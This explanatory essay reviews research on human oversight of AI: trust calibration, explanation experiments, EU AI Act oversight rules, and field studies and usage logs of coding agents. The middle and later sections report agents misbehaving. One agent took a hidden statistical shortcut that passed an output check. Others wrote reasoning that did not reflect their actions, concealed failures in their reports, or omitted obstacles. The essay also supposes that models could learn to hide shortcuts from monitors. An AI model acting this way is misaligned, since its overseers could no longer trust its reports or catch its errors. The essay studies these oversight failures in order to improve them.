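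Sanneman and Shah also argue that a more accurate model can make a person and model perform worse together. Their example is a medical imaging system whose errors are hard for a doctor to notice. Suppose a complex model misreads 5 scans in 100 and the doctor catches 10% of these errors, while a simpler model misreads 8 and the doctor catches half. If the doctor never overrules a correct reading, 4.5 errors remain with the complex model and 4 with the simpler one. But if the complex model misreads only 4 scans and the doctor still catches 10% of the errors, 3.6 remain, and the complex model is the better choice. The case for simpler models weakens as complex ones improve, unless doctors also catch a smaller share of the complex models' errors.

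### Whether trust needs a track record or a mechanism

People can predict a system from its track record without understanding its mechanism. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can beat the best human players. Anyone who could foresee all its moves could play as well as it does, but people can predict that it will win without foreseeing them. Operators likewise need to predict where a system will fail more than they need to predict each action.

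A track record has to be long to provide much assurance. If a system has worked *n* times without a failure, and the uses are independent and similar, its failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%. If the developer updates the system every month and an operator uses it 200 times a month, the record of each version cannot rule out a failure rate of 1.5%. Combining the records of several versions helps only if the updates changed nothing important.

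Understanding how a system works is most useful in situations where it has no track record, but people often understand a learned model only partly. An extracted rule or a heatmap may fit the cases they have examined and still mislead them about new ones. Developers can test an explanation by using it to make predictions. For example, if they believe that a model relies on a certain feature, they can alter that feature and see whether the output changes as expected.

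To calibrate their trust, operators need to predict how well the system will perform in the case at hand. Understanding the mechanism is one way to do this. For routine work with a stable version of the system, a good track record is enough, and is better evidence than a plausible but untested explanation. In rare conditions, or where a single failure would be a disaster, no record may be long enough. Operators then need either some knowledge of the mechanism or a warning that the record no longer applies. Predictability is therefore more basic than understandability, the other half of Endsley's definition of transparency.

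Operators still need to understand what the system is doing to correct it, but they may not need to know how it works inside. For example, the Lion Air crew who landed safely had never heard of MCAS.

### Agents that revise their own plans

AI agents are harder to predict. They plan and carry out tasks over many steps, often using other software. Lou and colleagues identify three kinds of uncertainty about them: what an agent will do as its plan unfolds, whether its output is well founded, and whether its objectives and abilities will stay the same.

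Members of a human team can usually correct misunderstandings by comparing what they expected with what happened. Lou and colleagues argue that this process can fail with an agent. The agent may revise its plan faster than a person can follow, and an early step may limit later options. People may also approve a series of steps that each look reasonable but together produce a result they did not intend. For example, an agent told to cut travel costs might choose cheaper flights, then switch to non-refundable tickets, and finally cancel trips it rates as unimportant.

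Lou and colleagues use the term "oversight decoupling" for cases where people and an agent agree on the state of a task, but the people have lost track of how the agent makes decisions. They conclude that shared awareness is necessary but not sufficient for oversight. Their paper is a commentary without an experiment, so it cannot show how often oversight decoupling happens.

Agents that often change their priorities conflict with Endsley's theory less than they seem to. Her list of what operators need to know includes the system's goals and projected actions, so an operator who has missed a change in the agent's priorities lacks awareness in her sense. The greater difficulty is that operators may be unable to keep up with such frequent changes. Awareness is also harder to measure. If an agent could take any of several paths, there is no single right answer to what it will do next, so researchers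 have to compare the range of outcomes the person expects with the range the agent might produce.

Lou and colleagues recommend checkpoints as well as more information. An agent might need new approval before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to another system. These checkpoints leave the operator less to predict, but only if the operator understands what approving each request would allow. Saghafian and colleagues similarly hold that an overseer needs both enough knowledge of the system and the power to intervene.

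### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to understand and control high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and medicine. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to understand their output and use it appropriately. They must also come with instructions that cover their purpose, accuracy and limitations. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

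Much of Article 14 matches Endsley's advice. However, it does not explicitly require that overseers can predict what the system will do next, although they could hardly detect "unexpected performance" without some expectation. It also calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A safe stop is hard to design for some systems. Bainbridge pointed out, for example, that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised rather than shut down.

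Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Endsley's evidence that people misjudge their own awareness is another reason to doubt that a warning will be enough.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated July 8, 2026, amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the part of the Act that contains both articles will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

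Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a confidence display and a stop button, but only a test with users can show whether they notice the system's errors and stop it in time. Endsley wants such tests before a system goes into use and again before the release of each changed version.

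## Experiments and field studies with AI advice and AI agents

Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested whether people notice a machine-learning model's errors. In most of these experiments, they examine whether people use a model's advice better when they can see how the model works or read a reason for its advice. Designers hope such explanations will give users the understanding they need under Endsley's theory.

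### A visible model of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula fitted to past sales in New York. One version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot of floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the prices it produced. The two versions predicted the same price for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from what people could see.

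In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, so the display made the model more predictable. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with its formula hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

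The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two-feature formula priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same results.

Participants in these experiments predicted better but did not rely on the model more wisely. This is weaker evidence against Endsley's theory than it seems, because they mostly had to predict ordinary prices, while informed trust depends more on knowing where a model will fail. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so participants could have foreseen trouble with a third one, but they apparently did not use this information.

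The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd mix of rooms, and that guessing the model's prediction first might have pulled people's own estimates towards it. In the fourth, they dropped the guessing and told half the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't told, those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model. Participants who were told corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they did so.

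A plain warning about an unusual case improved performance more than a full view of the model. The researchers wrote the warning themselves and showed it only for unusual apartments, so it raised no false alarms. An automatic detector would be less helpful.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Early studies of AI explanations usually found that the explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in these studies were much better at the task than the people. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time working alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone recognised 87%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such a model will improve their decisions, even if they can't tell when its advice is wrong.

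Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words, and for LSAT questions it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

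On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw its answers and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced it reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer improved decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the model's mistakes there, so participants learned to rely on it less.

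They also tried explanations that changed with the model's confidence. When the model was confident, the explanation supported only its answer. When it was unsure, the explanation also gave the case for the alternative. People then agreed less often with the model's doubtful advice, which is a step towards better calibration, but they did not make more correct decisions. To decide correctly, a person who doubts the advice must also find a better answer.

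Participants' opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to how well they performed with it. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by experts found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, although the two groups performed about equally well. Bansal and colleagues showed the model's confidence to everyone who had its help, so their experiments measure what explanations add to an answer with a confidence rating, not to an answer shown without one.

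The form of an explanation can affect how well people perform. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier studies that compared highlighting influential features with showing similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance, in a task with tabular data and in one with text. With the tabular data, people who saw highlights did worse than the control group. Examples may help because people can compare them with the case in front of them, while highlights show only what the model responded to.

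### Wrong mental models in StarCraft II

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which people had more time to learn how a model behaved. The study was part of a US defence research programme on explainable AI. Participants who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours commanded marines in a small custom version. They could play alone or with help from a learned agent.

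The researchers made the agent fail in about a third of the enemy attacks, according to hidden rules. Under one rule, it stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. Nobody would expect a human teammate to fail for that reason. Some participants understood the explanation, which was correct, but rejected it because the rule made no sense to them.

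Others based their mental models on their experience of commercial games, whose designers take care to make computer-controlled characters behave as players expect. After a few failures, some players decided that the agent was terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Some said that it was scared or overwhelmed. People also read elaborate tactics into simple behaviour such as attacking the nearest enemy. One player, for example, thought that the agent was going for the biggest enemy and controlling its marines individually.

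Endsley cites this study as evidence that people hold on to wrong mental models of AI, but it also shows that teaching can correct those models. After participants had played with the agent, an experimenter guided them through a replay that showed which facts about the game had led to each of its actions, and which changes would have led to a different one. The experimenter also had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Afterwards, participants were better at judging when the agent would do well, used it more selectively and performed better. Some worked around the agent's faults, for example by drawing enemies out of the bottom left of the map.

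This is good evidence for Endsley's claim that a better mental model leads to better-calibrated reliance and, in turn, better performance. The explanations came last, so some of the improvement may be due to practice, although Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. The guided replay was also much more thorough than the line or two of text that most AI products offer.

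Because the faults were planted, the explanations had something definite to describe, which may not be true of a learned model. Druce and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. When they removed the enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations rather than learning a general rule for avoiding enemies. An explanation that it was avoiding enemies would have been plausible but false, and anyone who believed it would have mispredicted how the agent played once the game changed.

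### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The paper also reports that Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated a model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. This second finding is direct evidence of badly calibrated trust, whereas Kim's result concerns reliance.

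Showing people sources has worked better than showing them explanations. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), sources that people can check reduced their reliance on wrong answers and supported their reliance on right ones, both of which well-calibrated reliance requires. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding a direct answer also reduced overreliance, but often took more of people's time and did not reliably make them more selective about which answers they relied on.

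Readers also become more careful when an answer contradicts itself. However, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. If a model makes the same mistake every time, readers see no contradiction that would make them more careful.

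Better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust* describes an experiment in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell which answers with a given score were wrong. If 70 of 100 such answers are right, a person who trusts each one at 70% still doesn't know which 30 to reject.

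*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. Participants answered LSAT questions with one of four kinds of help.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Correct answer despite wrong advice | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
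| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who accepted every answer would therefore have scored 60%, more than any group except the one given the language model's explanations. That group accepted more of the right advice and recovered more often from the wrong advice, so its reliance was better calibrated and it scored higher. Participants' ratings of understanding, clarity and trust were also highest for these explanations, and the higher trust was justified here.

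Out of every 100 questions, 40 came with wrong advice. People who saw the language model's explanations still got 21 of those 40 wrong, compared with 29 for people who saw only the answer. The percentages could come from as few as 200 answers in each group, so the true gains could be noticeably smaller or larger.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations gave no benefit on LSAT questions, but their explanations were at most two sentences long. A fuller argument may be easier to check, and an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. For an argument about a drug's side effects or a company's accounts, the reader has to look something up, which may be why checkable sources help in studies where people ask a language model for facts.

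### Agents in a biology laboratory

An agent may take hundreds of steps before it produces anything for a person to judge. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) reports fieldwork done for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well coding agents do routine research.

One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speed was by chance close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output alone. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

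This case shows that operators cannot always base informed trust on checking results. The result was acceptable, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the agent could do such analyses, because the next fly might not be average.

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher checked the analysis with a simple graph of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. Gross errors are easy to see in this graph, but small ones may not be visible. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the graph still looks right, but if a leg stays in each position for about ten frames, roughly one label in ten will be wrong.

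The graph is a good example of display transparency because it shows very little of the agent's activity. The researcher had chosen a sign that would look wrong if the analysis no longer matched the fly. A complete record is often too long to use. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, for one trivial question.

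Scientists can avoid some of this checking by specifying the method in advance, but then they do more of the work themselves. The laboratory compared short instructions, which left the method to the agent, with detailed ones that supplied intermediate steps and background. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions but used more computation with the detailed ones. The supervisor also worried that detailed instructions might contain the solution, which would make a success weak evidence of the agent's ability.

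Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can observe what it is doing and have real control over it. They argue that developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the knowledge people need to use them. Knowledge and observation correspond closely to Endsley's mental models and situation awareness. Her list of influences on trust leaves out control, which mattered to the army pilots in Vogl's experiment.

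The fieldwork shows how such failures happen but not how often, and it did not measure trust. These scientists were looking for faults and already knew the answers to the tasks, so they probably found more faults than a researcher who wanted the answer and had a deadline would.

### How supervision changes with experience

Usage logs cover far more people but in less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions gave it this permission for all actions in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

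Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between stops. Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The inference is reasonable, but the logs show only that reliance changed, not whether it became better calibrated. To judge calibration, researchers would need to know which of the agent's actions were mistakes and how many of those mistakes users stopped. The settings may also explain part of the rise in interruptions, because a user who approves each action can refuse one without interrupting. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32%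 share applies to experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or corrections in about 3 turns out of 100.

The logs are also not proof that experience caused the change. People who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times, so the experienced group may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

In a sample of individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, the share with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, which reduces the harm from a missed error. However, Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

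According to Anthropic's figures from its own staff, the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent was improving over the same months, so the drop in interventions was probably a result of its better work rather than the cause.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

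Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears away the abilities it requires. Users must judge whether each step is safe and correct while trying to finish a task. Frequent approval requests tire them, and they start approving without reading. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills fresh. Developers may then use people's responses to train the next model, so careless approvals could reinforce poor work.

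This position paper extends Bainbridge's argument to agents and reports no experiment of its own. It cites, among other research, a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These developers took shortcuts, but the study does not show that they had lost the ability to do better.

A 2025 study, described in an article in Communications of the ACM, measured a loss of skill among endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. Their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without it, which matters if the AI fails or is unavailable. The study did not measure how well they caught the AI's mistakes while using it, but a doctor who finds fewer lesions unaided will probably also notice fewer that the AI has missed.

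For office work, the case still rests mainly on reasoning. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and asks when the lawyer would lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out. New lawyers may be worse off, since they might never acquire that ability. Reviewing could also preserve some skill or build a different one, and only measurements over several years would show how much.

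Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important points and to help overseers recover their situation awareness. They want employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. Pauses are useful only if they are few. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, two of which need a decision from the user. If it asks about all 200 and a tired user examines one in ten, the user will examine an average of 0.2 of the two important steps. If it asks about only ten steps, including the two important ones, and the user examines eight, the average rises to 1.6. To achieve this, the designer or the agent has to be able to identify which ten steps to ask about.

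### Whether a model's own account can supply transparency

Unlike an autopilot, a language model can state a plan, write out its reasoning as it works and report what it did. If these accounts were complete and true, they would provide much of the information on Endsley's list with little effort. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' written reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures.

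OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. How much a model discloses therefore depends partly on the product's instructions, so people who use the same model elsewhere may get less complete reports.

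An omission of this kind can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 100 of 1,000 tasks. If it mentions 90 of these obstacles, the other 910 reports look clean, but 10 of them (1.1%) omit an obstacle. If it mentions only 60, then 40 of the 940 clean-looking reports (4.3%) omit one. The reader sees a third fewer reports of trouble and may conclude that the agent has improved.

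Training could cause the same illusion. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Either way, someone who judged the model by its reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and trust it more, even if the reasoning had become a worse guide to its behaviour.

OpenAI's result concerns the accuracy of the models' accounts, not how much readers trust those accounts. It shows that the accounts alone cannot make the models transparent. When a model admits to a shortcut or an obstacle, the admission is worth acting on, and OpenAI includes written reasoning in its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's work inside the company. An account that mentions no such problem is much weaker evidence that none occurred, because its value depends on how often the model leaves problems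 out. Users do not know that rate, and it can change with the next version.

An agent's questions may be more useful than its reports, because they come while the user can still change the outcome. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its requests increased faster than users' interruptions as tasks became more complex. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

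Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on any part of a result to see the steps and reasoning that produced it. The steps should come from a log of the agent's commands. In the fruit fly task, users could see from such a log that the group's average came from one fly, whereas the agent might write in its summary only that it had averaged the flies' speeds.
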